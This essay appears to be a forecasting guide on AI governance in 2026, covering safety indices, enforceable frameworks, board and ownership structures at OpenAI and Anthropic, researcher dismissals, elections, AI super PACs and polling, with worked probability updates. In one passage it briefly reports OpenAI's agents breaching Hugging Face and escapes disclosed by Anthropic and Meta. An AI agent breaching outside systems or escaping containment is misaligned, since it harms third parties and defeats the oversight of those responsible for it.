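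The latest broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. Reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks.

| Company | Overall grade | Change since winter 2025 | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | None | B- |
| OpenAI | C | Down from C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | None | C |
| Meta | D+ | Up from D | C- |
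| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | Down from D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | None | D- |
| xAI | F | Down from D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | Down from D | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded before | F |

No company scored above D+ on "existential safety", and six of the nine failed. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, which may influence what it chooses to measure. The index is also mostly a judgment of how good a company's practices are rather than a measure of how many promises it keeps, so a company with modest promises could keep all of them and still fail.

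Scores based on public documents can be too generous as well as too harsh. Readers of Anthropic's August report could learn that the company's acceleration was below a factor of two, but not whether it was 1.2 or 1.97. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other developers. This may well be true, but the redactions leave outsiders to rely on METR's judgment.

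Firms often answer accusations by disputing what they promised. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing safety information at the same time. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments. It had labelled the March version experimental and published a safety document some weeks later. When a watchdog accused OpenAI in 2026 of breaching its framework, the company called its own wording ambiguous. Checking whether a company could give such an answer is useful before forecasting whether critics will prove a breach.

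### When a promise becomes enforceable

California's law now requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the EU's code of practice gives the Commission a similar standard for companies that have signed it. Companies can still change their frameworks under both. In California, a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that expects to miss a requirement in its framework can therefore lawfully weaken the requirement first, if it discloses the change.

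Enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance it would break a promise it wants to make. Under California's cap of $1 million per violation, the expected fine is at most $100,000. Under the EU's limit, it could in theory reach €60 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The EU rules should therefore make lawyers draft frameworks more cautiously than California's do, although the code also sets minimum contents that a signatory can't leave out.

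OpenAI and Anthropic separate what the law requires from their other safety practices. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet California's law and the EU code. The framework includes a section on how the company may update it. OpenAI keeps practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also covers legal requirements in separate compliance documents and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

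There are innocent reasons for this split. The laws define terms such as "catastrophic risk" in their own ways, and a company operating in several places may want one document for its regulators and another for its overall approach. The timing also gives little reason to think that enforcement led companies to weaken their promises. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, five months before California passed its law. Anthropic dropped its pause promise eight weeks after that law took effect, but it cited competition, and Karnofsky wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year.

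Even so, a forecaster should expect enforceable promises to be fewer and more likely to be kept. Suppose a company used to make ten promises and keep 70% of them, or seven. If it now makes six enforceable promises and keeps 95% of them, it keeps 5.7 on average. Its compliance rate has risen, but it does slightly less of what it originally promised. Questions about a company's "framework" also need to specify which document they mean, because breaking the voluntary one may have no consequences under these laws.

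### A dated promise and a vague one

Anthropic has promised to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). A rough base rate can come from the dated promises described above, limited to large American developers. Seven of them were original signatories in Seoul, and six published a full framework on time, counting xAI's draft as a miss. The other four cases split evenly:

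- Anthropic was three days late with its evaluations in 2024.
- xAI was about three months late with its revised framework.
- Anthropic's August 2026 risk report came within six months of the policy that required it.
- Anthropic finished improving its search for ways around its safeguards on 6 October 2026, ahead of a target of 1 January 2027, as Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records.

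That makes 8 of 11. The cautious formula used for earlier small samples gives (8 + 1) / (11 + 2), or about 69%. The sample is small and favours cases that someone reported.

For a particular promise, it helps to split the estimate into three parts:

P(kept) = P(promise still stands) × P(company acts on time | it stands) × P(judge accepts the result | company acts)

The January promise is due in six weeks, and Amodei's essay already outlines the legislation he wants. The company calls its roadmap goals "not hard commitments", so it could still postpone this one. Reasonable figures are 97%, 90% and 98%, which multiply to about 86%. That is well above the base rate, mainly because the company seems to have done much of the work already.

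The signatories of the Paris Call, by contrast, promised outside testing "where appropriate". Over the next year, Microsoft's promise will almost certainly still stand (98%), and an outside body will very likely test at least one of its models (95%). But a judge would have to decide whether enough of its models were tested. If a strict judge has a 50% chance of accepting the result, roughly in line with the average score in the White House study, the forecast that Microsoft keeps its promise is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.50, or 47%. If a generous judge has a 95% chance of accepting it, the forecast is 88%.

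The two forecasts differ by 41 points even though they assume the same behaviour by Microsoft. A better question would be whether, by 9 November 2027, Microsoft will have named an outside body that tested its most capable model before release. The probability might be lower than 88%, but differences between forecasts would reflect different expectations about what Microsoft will do.

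## How ownership and boards affect a firm's commitments

Anthropic's board can approve a new version of the company's safety policy at any time, so anyone forecasting whether a promise in the policy will survive has to consider who chooses the board. In most companies, the shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Several frontier developers have changed this arrangement, either to protect a mission from investors or to keep the founders in charge.

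### Who controls each developer

Directors of an ordinary corporation must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. Courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors make in good faith and with reasonable information, so a board can hold back a dangerous model if it thinks an accident would cost shareholders more than the delay. The board has less freedom to sacrifice shareholders' money to benefit the public. In 2010, for example, a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence that the founders of the classified-ads site Craigslist had adopted to protect its community-minded culture from eBay, a minority shareholder.

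Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh the shareholders' financial interests against those of other affected people and a public purpose written into the company's charter. This lets them give up profit for safety but does little to force them to. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and at a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Shareholders can also vote to drop the public benefit status. xAI had given up a similar status in Nevada by May 2024, the month it signed the Seoul commitments, but the change became widely known only in August 2025.

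A nonprofit can also control a company by choosing its directors. The nonprofit must serve its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general can take it to court if it doesn't.

Founders keep control through shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has about 61% of the votes at Meta with roughly 13% of the shares. A founder with a majority of the votes can keep a costly promise that other investors oppose, or drop it without anyone else's approval.

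| Developer | Legal form | Who chooses most directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, listed | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes |
| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation | Mark Zuckerberg |
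| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary listed corporation | Elon Musk |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | Ordinary listed corporations | Shareholders, with one vote per share |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of Alibaba, a listed company | A partnership of senior managers, which nominates them |
| DeepSeek | Private company | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng |

### OpenAI: the power to dismiss a chief executive

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft had invested billions in the subsidiary but had no direct say in its governance, Silicon UK reported. On 17 November the board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for Altman's return. He was back after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic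 Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

Accounts differ on the role safety played in the affair. An independent review found that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the three directors who lost their seats had focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on its risks.

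The board had full legal authority to fire Altman, but it couldn't run the company without its staff. A forecast that a board will impose a safety decision on management therefore needs three estimates:

P(decision sticks) = P(board learns of the problem) × P(it acts | it learns) × P(the decision stands | it acts)

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and he was reinstated within days. Based on that one case, Laplace's rule of succession gives a (0 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 33%, chance that the next such board decision would stand. But a single case about a chief executive's candour is weak evidence about how a dispute over a model would end.

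### What the nonprofit kept in 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop the change, and they used that leverage to negotiate conditions:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
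- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but may not sit on that board.
- Within a year, at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, had to be people who did not also sit on the company's board.
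- The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes in governance.

Formally, this gives the nonprofit more power over safety than a public benefit corporation normally offers, because directors don't have to balance safety against profit at all. The overlap between the boards weakens that power. At the time of the restructuring, Kolter was the only foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board, so any foundation decision to overrule the company would have come mostly from the company's own directors. The foundation's stake, worth about $130 billion at the time, also gave it a large financial interest in OpenAI's growth.

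Outsiders may never learn how the committee uses its veto. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee may not need to use its veto, since managers who expect a refusal can postpone the release themselves. If there is a 10% chance that the committee seriously objects to a planned release in 2027, a 30% chance that it then formally orders a halt, and a 50% chance that the order becomes public, the probability of a publicly known halt is 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50, or 1.5%. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 would count as such a halt only if the committee had ordered it.

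### Anthropic: a trust, seven founders and the staff

Anthropic lets people with no financial stake in the company choose most of its directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees, who serve one-year terms and pick their successors in consultation with Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, the trust holds a single Class T share that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The share gives the trust no vote on general shareholder matters and no right to profits.

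Another special share, Class F, belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The founders had no extra voting power before the listing. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Lichtenberg's figures imply a total of about 17 billion shares, so the seven together own roughly 10% of the company but control more than half the general vote.

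The main power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is to replace directors. Under the company's IPO filing, trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). The trust's original terms let a supermajority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, though the required supermajority was to grow over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

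OpenAI's board lost to its chief executive in 2023 because staff backed him. Anthropic's trust protects its mission well against outside investors, but much less well against the company's own leaders when employees agree with them.

The trust has also been slow to use the power it has. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) counted seven board seats in early October, four of them for the trust to fill. One of the four had been empty since a director resigned in May. Trust-appointed directors therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. A forecasting question about whether the trust "controls the board" could have resolved either way, depending on whether it referred to legal rights or filled seats.

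The four current trustees are a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. If so, they are more likely to step in over a conflict of interest than over a disputed test result.

### What a stock market listing changes

In its first filing, in October, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg reports. It also told buyers of ordinary shares that they generally couldn't affect the outcome of any vote. The later amendment has a separate section on the risks of the company's governance structure, and its cover states that directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit. These disclosures will make it hard for an investor who later objects to a costly safety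 decision to claim they weren't warned.

Mowshowitz complains that the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He also reads it as ruling out a slowdown unless other developers slow down too. A month later, Amodei revealed the six-week training delay, which Anthropic had begun without waiting for its rivals. Lawyers write these filings to limit liability, so forecasters shouldn't treat them as a full account of what the company will do.

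Securities law penalizes false statements about a policy, whether or not the policy itself is good. Shareholders who sue over an ordinary corporate statement must show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Buyers who can trace their shares to an offering don't have to prove intent if the offering document was false. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November. If a false statement about safety in the prospectus caused a 5% loss on those shares, the damages could approach $4 billion, thousands of times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

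Firms that break vague promises are still fairly safe from shareholder suits. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's ethics code, because the court considered the code aspirational. A court might view Anthropic's promise to delay development "as needed" the same way, but probably not a false statement that the company had completed a particular test.

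Dropping a policy openly is also much safer than breaking it quietly, because a truthful announcement doesn't deceive anyone. So after a company lists its shares, a forecaster should consider a concealed breach less likely and a published revision more likely. The overall chance that a costly promise survives may hardly change. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to list in 2027. If it does, it will face the same incentives.

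Listing also brings financial pressure that special voting shares can't remove. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand before the listing. Shareholders who can't outvote the founders can still sell, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested some investors might discount the stock because of the company's public benefit status.

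### Committees, auditors and reporting channels

Forecasting questions about internal checks often ask whether a check exists, which is much easier to verify than whether it works. Any large American developer is likely to have a board safety committee, partly because having one protects directors. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let a suit over a deadly listeria outbreak proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell because they had allegedly set up no board-level system to monitor food safety. The White House accord also includes a promise of board oversight, so a question should ask for something more, such as a published decision by the committee.

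"Internal audit" also needs a definition, because at listed companies the term usually refers to staff who check financial controls. A developer could have an excellent internal audit department that never examines a model. Nasdaq's rules require an audit committee of independent directors, but they exempt companies with a controlling shareholder, such as Anthropic, from the requirement that most of the board be independent.

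Anthropic says it has three channels for employees to raise safety concerns, including an anonymous one for reporting possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The anonymous channel almost certainly exists, because SB 53 requires large developers to offer one. It is harder to find out whether employees trust it. There is little public evidence, and some of it comes from disputes over dismissals.

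On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI maintained that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

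The public accounts don't show who is right, since a researcher can have a legitimate concern and also break a confidentiality rule. SB 53 might not have protected the three anyway, because it covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to investigate, but not reports to private evaluators.

Two earlier cases were also disputed. In 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers who had worked on safety over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. In early 2026 it dismissed a safety executive who had opposed plans for erotic content on ChatGPT. According to the radio station KFGO, OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called this "absolutely false".

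That makes three publicised episodes in about 32 months. At a constant rate, the chance of another within a year is 1 − e^(−1.125), or 68%. Leaving out the first episode, which starts the count, lowers the chance to 53%. Both estimates apply to the question of whether OpenAI will dismiss someone who works on safety. Asking whether it will fire someone "for raising safety concerns" would probably lead to a dispute over motive.

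### Has structure predicted behaviour?

So far, a firm's ownership and board structure have predicted little about its safety promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have very different owners and boards, yet all four retreated from their promises to pause. Anthropic's trust didn't prevent the company from dropping its promise in February 2026, but the trust had not yet appointed a majority of the board by then.

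The Future of Life Institute's grades seem to offer more support for unusual structures, since Anthropic came first and the founder-controlled Meta and xAI did worse. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the same overall grade despite their very different legal structures. Founders who worry about AI risk are also more likely to create a trust or a public benefit corporation, so the structure may reflect their concern and have little effect of its own. There are too few companies to separate the effect of the structure from that of the founders' views. If a forecaster already knows a company's record and its leaders' views, its legal form should probably change an estimate by only a few percentage points.

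Whether a shareholder proposal on AI can pass depends partly on whether the firm has a controlling shareholder. In 2024, a proposal that Apple report on its use of AI won about 37% of the vote. Apple has no controlling shareholder, so a somewhat more popular proposal could pass there, or at Microsoft or Amazon. At Meta, outside shareholders can't pass a safety resolution that Zuckerberg opposes even if they all vote for it, so the forecast probability of one passing should be close to zero.

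## How incidents, elections, money and public opinion change the odds

A forecaster can set a starting probability from base rates, procedure and the people in charge. News arrives almost every week, and most of it should change that probability less than the headlines suggest.

### Updating with odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a 20% forecast means odds of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. To account for new evidence, a forecaster multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much likelier the evidence is if the rule will pass than if it won't:

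new odds = old odds × P(evidence | rule passes) / P(evidence | rule fails)

Suppose a forecaster gives an AI bill a 20% chance of passing this year, and then an AI agent causes a costly accident. The forecaster thinks there was a 45% chance of such an accident if the bill was going to pass and a 30% chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.45 / 0.30, or 1.5. A 20% chance equals odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, so the new odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, and the new probability is 0.375 / 1.375, or 27%.

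The same estimates imply that a year without an accident should lower the forecast to about 16%, because the ratio is then 0.55 / 0.70. If forecasters react to accidents but not to quiet periods, their forecasts will gradually become too high.

Forecasters shouldn't multiply the odds by 1.5 again after a second accident of the same kind, because legislators who ignored the first will probably ignore the next. If they multiply by only 1.1, the forecast rises to 29%, compared with 36% if they use 1.5 again.

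### The incidents of 2026

The most prominent AI failure of summer 2026 was the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes of their own. In the autumn, attacks by people using AI became much more common. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, though not all of these attacks involved AI.

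Congress enacted no new duty for frontier developers within three months of the July breach. Two agreements that didn't need a vote in Congress did go through: the White House got its voluntary accord ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for incident alerts in the same month.

Some government actions that looked like responses to incidents were already under way. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but they had published a draft of it in June. The European Commission gained the power to fine model developers in August, on a date lawmakers had set in 2024. Before attributing a new rule to an incident, a forecaster should check whether the rule had already been drafted or scheduled.

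States may have moved further. Trahan writes that California will soon certify the independent evaluators who work with frontier developers, and that New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act. Both states had been working on the subject for years, so the breach may have had little to do with these plans.

### Why some disasters lead to laws

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), and described three mostly separate streams in policymaking: people notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and politics changes with elections and the national mood. A law becomes likely when all three meet, which Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so a proposal usually has to exist before the disaster, and someone with influence has to push it.

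Several American cases fit this account.

| Event | Was a proposal ready? | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toxic medicine kills more than 100 people, 1937 | Yes, a bill from 1933 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | 8 months |
| Americans learn of birth defects from thalidomide, July 1962 | Yes, a bill from 1961 | Stricter drug approval | 3 months |
| Bhopal chemical leak, December 1984 | Partly, in state and local laws | Duty to disclose chemical hazards | 22 months |
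| Exxon Valdez oil spill, March 1989 | Yes, after years of debate on liability | Oil Pollution Act | 17 months |
| WorldCom accounting fraud, June 2002 | Yes, a Senate committee had just approved a bill | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 5 weeks |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, April 2010 | The House passed a bill in July | No new drilling safety statute | – |
| Equifax data breach, September 2017 | Several privacy bills | Free credit freezes, but no general privacy law | 8 months for the freezes |

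Five major laws from seven disasters is not a base rate, because the table lists famous cases and omits forgotten accidents that led to nothing. The table is more useful for timing, since it shows that the two fastest laws started from bills already before Congress.

The Equifax breach is probably the closest match for the Hugging Face breach. It exposed the data of about 147 million people but killed no one, and Congress passed a narrow remedy without settling the larger question. The Hugging Face breach did far less damage. Frontier bills were ready in July 2026, but Cruz wanted to displace state laws and Trump opposed legislation, so the bills lacked the political support they needed.

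According to CyberScoop, the attackers behind the autumn cyberattacks used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. Requiring American developers to publish safety frameworks would hardly stop them. Legislators may respond by funding cyber defence or regulating the resale of access, so the attacks should change a forecast for a frontier bill less than a forecast for a new cybersecurity law.

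### Elections

An election can change the politics in Kingdon's account overnight, but a forecaster should respond only to the unexpected part of the result. Suppose that before the vote, a law had a 30% chance of passing under a Democratic Congress and a 15% chance otherwise, and Democrats had a 70% chance of winning both chambers. The forecast should already have been 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.15, or 25.5%. If Democrats win both chambers, it rises to 30%, an increase of 4.5 percentage points.

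The size of the Democrats' victory in November 2026 was more surprising than the victory itself. Hashim wrote that they might win more seats than almost anyone had predicted. But the president can still veto a bill, so the result doesn't justify a near-certain forecast that one will become law.

Which candidates win can also matter more than how many. Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, won a seat in the House. He clearly fits Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur, someone who spends years promoting a proposal and waits for a chance to get it adopted. But his election alone should barely change a forecast, because a new member of a 435-seat chamber has little power over its agenda.

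Republicans may also be reconsidering. Sean Spicer, Trump's former press secretary, argues that his party lost ground on AI safety and should write Trump's accord into law (Spicer (2026), in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*). Spicer no longer holds office, so it would be better evidence if Republican senators started making the same argument.

### The rival committees

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in 2026. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts Anthropic's gifts to a nonprofit in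 the Public First network at $40 million. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gifts on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

Sledge found that the two networks, Public First and Leading the Future, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, the assemblymember behind New York's RAISE Act, was running for Congress in Manhattan. Public First backed him and Leading the Future opposed him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so Leading the Future beat its target but did not get an opponent of regulation.

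Both sides then avoided most close races. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on Bores | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million for |
| Competitive general elections | Lost all three it entered | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
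| Largest general election bet | Darline Graham, South Carolina Senate (lost) | – |

Totals for AI super PAC spending vary by source. Stan reports $79 million from all AI super PACs across 68 seats. Gage counts $72.3 million, of which groups favouring safety rules spent $44.4 million and their opponents $27.9 million. Estimates of the spending on Graham range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. A forecasting question about election money should therefore name the tracker that will settle it.

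Win rates are an even worse guide than totals, because a committee can raise its rate by giving money to candidates who would win anyway. The cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network, the model for the AI committees, advertised 86 wins in 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

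Leading the Future's three defeats prove little either. All three candidates were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. If each had an independent 30% chance of winning, the probability that all three would lose was 0.7³, or 34%, even if voters didn't care about AI. White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) counted nine defeats for the side backed by crypto and AI money in the first twelve competitive races called, a larger sample of the same swing against Republicans.

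Public First's results are a better test because it backed candidates from both parties for similar reasons. Gage lists four Democrats who won, but of the five Republicans she names, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Party evidently mattered far more than the network's money or its position on AI.

The advertisements often had nothing to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online campaigns. One promoted a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior", so voters who responded to either were not choosing an AI policy.

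Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), so Stan's $79 million in AI money was also only about 2% of the total. The money may work mainly as a threat. A legislator who fears a $10 million campaign might quietly drop a bill, and election results wouldn't show it. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's committees less after November. That seems right, although Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it will return in 2028.

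### Lobbying

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to allied super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. AI companies spend much less on direct lobbying. In federal disclosures for 2024, OpenAI reported $1.76 million, up from $260,000 the year before, while Anthropic reported $720,000 and Meta about $24 million.

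These totals don't show what a company asked for. Meta's covers everything from privacy to taxes, and Anthropic lobbies for some rules that other developers oppose. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 policy issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success, partly because both sides often have wealthy backers, as they do on AI. The side defending existing policy usually won, so lobbying is better at stopping a bill than at passing one. A change in a company's position, such as OpenAI's support for the Illinois law, therefore deserves more attention than a rise in its spending.

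### What the polls measure

Most Americans say they want AI regulation. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

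Neither question asked people to rank AI against anything else, and AI looks less important in exit polls from the 2026 midterms that allow a comparison. In an NBC poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, note that more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. When another exit poll asked for the most important issue, 39% named the economy and 33% the state of democracy, which left at most 28% for AI and all other issues combined (Nazworth (2026), in *Did Voters Care About Democracy?*).

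People also don't always vote in line with their opinion on an issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

Legislators care about how many votes an issue will move. Suppose 80,000 voters in a district support an AI bill and 10,000 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over it, backing the bill gains 800 votes and loses 1,000. Something similar happened with gun control in 2013. About 90% of Americans supported wider background checks on gun buyers, but a bill to require them got only 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed.

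Ballot measures put one issue to voters by itself, so people who would never change party over a data centre can still vote to ban one. The industry lost 40 of 41 local votes on data centres in November. Forecasters should therefore give opinion polls much more weight when the public will vote on the rule directly.

AI may be becoming a higher priority for voters. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against data centres or technology companies, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Candidates wouldn't pay for these advertisements if they thought nobody cared. But Smith notes that AI was rarely the headline issue, and Hashim doubts that it decided many votes outside local contests. People angry about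 electricity bills and noise also don't necessarily support audits of frontier models.

### Does rivalry with China block rules?

One argument against safety rules is that they would slow American developers while China let its own companies continue at full speed. The United States would then lose its lead, and the harm to its security would outweigh the benefits of the rules. Leading the Future makes a version of this argument, and Trump said in September that he was resisting guardrails to protect the American lead.

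Trahan replies that California's law has been in force since January and the state is still home to many of the leading AI companies. This is fair evidence against the claim that any rule would make America lose its lead. It is weak evidence about strict rules, because California's law mostly requires companies to publish and follow their own plans, and one year is a short test. China began issuing binding rules for its own AI services before any American state passed a frontier law, though those rules deal more with content than with catastrophic risk.

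Fear of China has probably mattered most in the White House, where one person's view can stop a federal bill, and least in state capitals. January 2025 provided a rough test of whether it changes votes. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Four months later the House voted to block state AI laws, but the Senate rejected the idea, and New York and California both enacted laws on frontier AI before the end of the year.

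Opponents of regulation mention China in almost every debate, whether or not the bill is about to fail, so hearing the argument again barely changes the odds of failure (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). A supporter abandoning a bill because of China would be stronger evidence that it will fail. Rivalry with China can also produce rules, such as the proposed chip export controls.

### How far to move on each

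The table ranks typical news by how much it should change the odds of a federal law for frontier developers within about a year. The multipliers are judgments because there are too few cases to calculate them.

| News | Multiply the odds by | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI disaster that kills many people, with a bill ready | 3 to 4 | It can change the president's position as well as the agenda |
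| An unexpected change in who controls Congress | About 2 | The winners choose which bills get a vote |
| A sharp rise in voters who name AI as their top issue | 1.3 | Legislators start to fear losing votes |
| An incident that injures no one | 1.1 to 1.3 | Governments can answer with voluntary measures |
| A heavy defeat for industry-funded candidates | 1.1 | Party explains most results |
| Another poll showing broad support for rules | 1.0 to 1.05 | Legislators already know |
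| Another warning about China | 1.0 | Opponents say it regardless |

The figure for a disaster is close to what the forecasts from the 2023 Metaculus workshop imply, but it depends on the other streams. For example, if the president has promised to veto any AI law, a disaster might multiply the odds by 1.5.

For voluntary commitments, by contrast, incidents should change forecasts more than elections do, because a company can sign a pledge within weeks of an embarrassing incident and a president can ask for one without consulting Congress.

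Forecasters can also count the same event more than once. In the first week of November 2026, a forecaster could read about the Democratic victory, the defeats of candidates backed by AI money and the exit polls on data centres. Doubling the odds for the election would raise a 20% forecast to 33%. Multiplying the odds by a further 1.2 for the defeats and 1.2 for the exit polls would raise it to 42%, even though both largely resulted from or described the same Democratic victory.

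## Two forecasts worked through from start to finish

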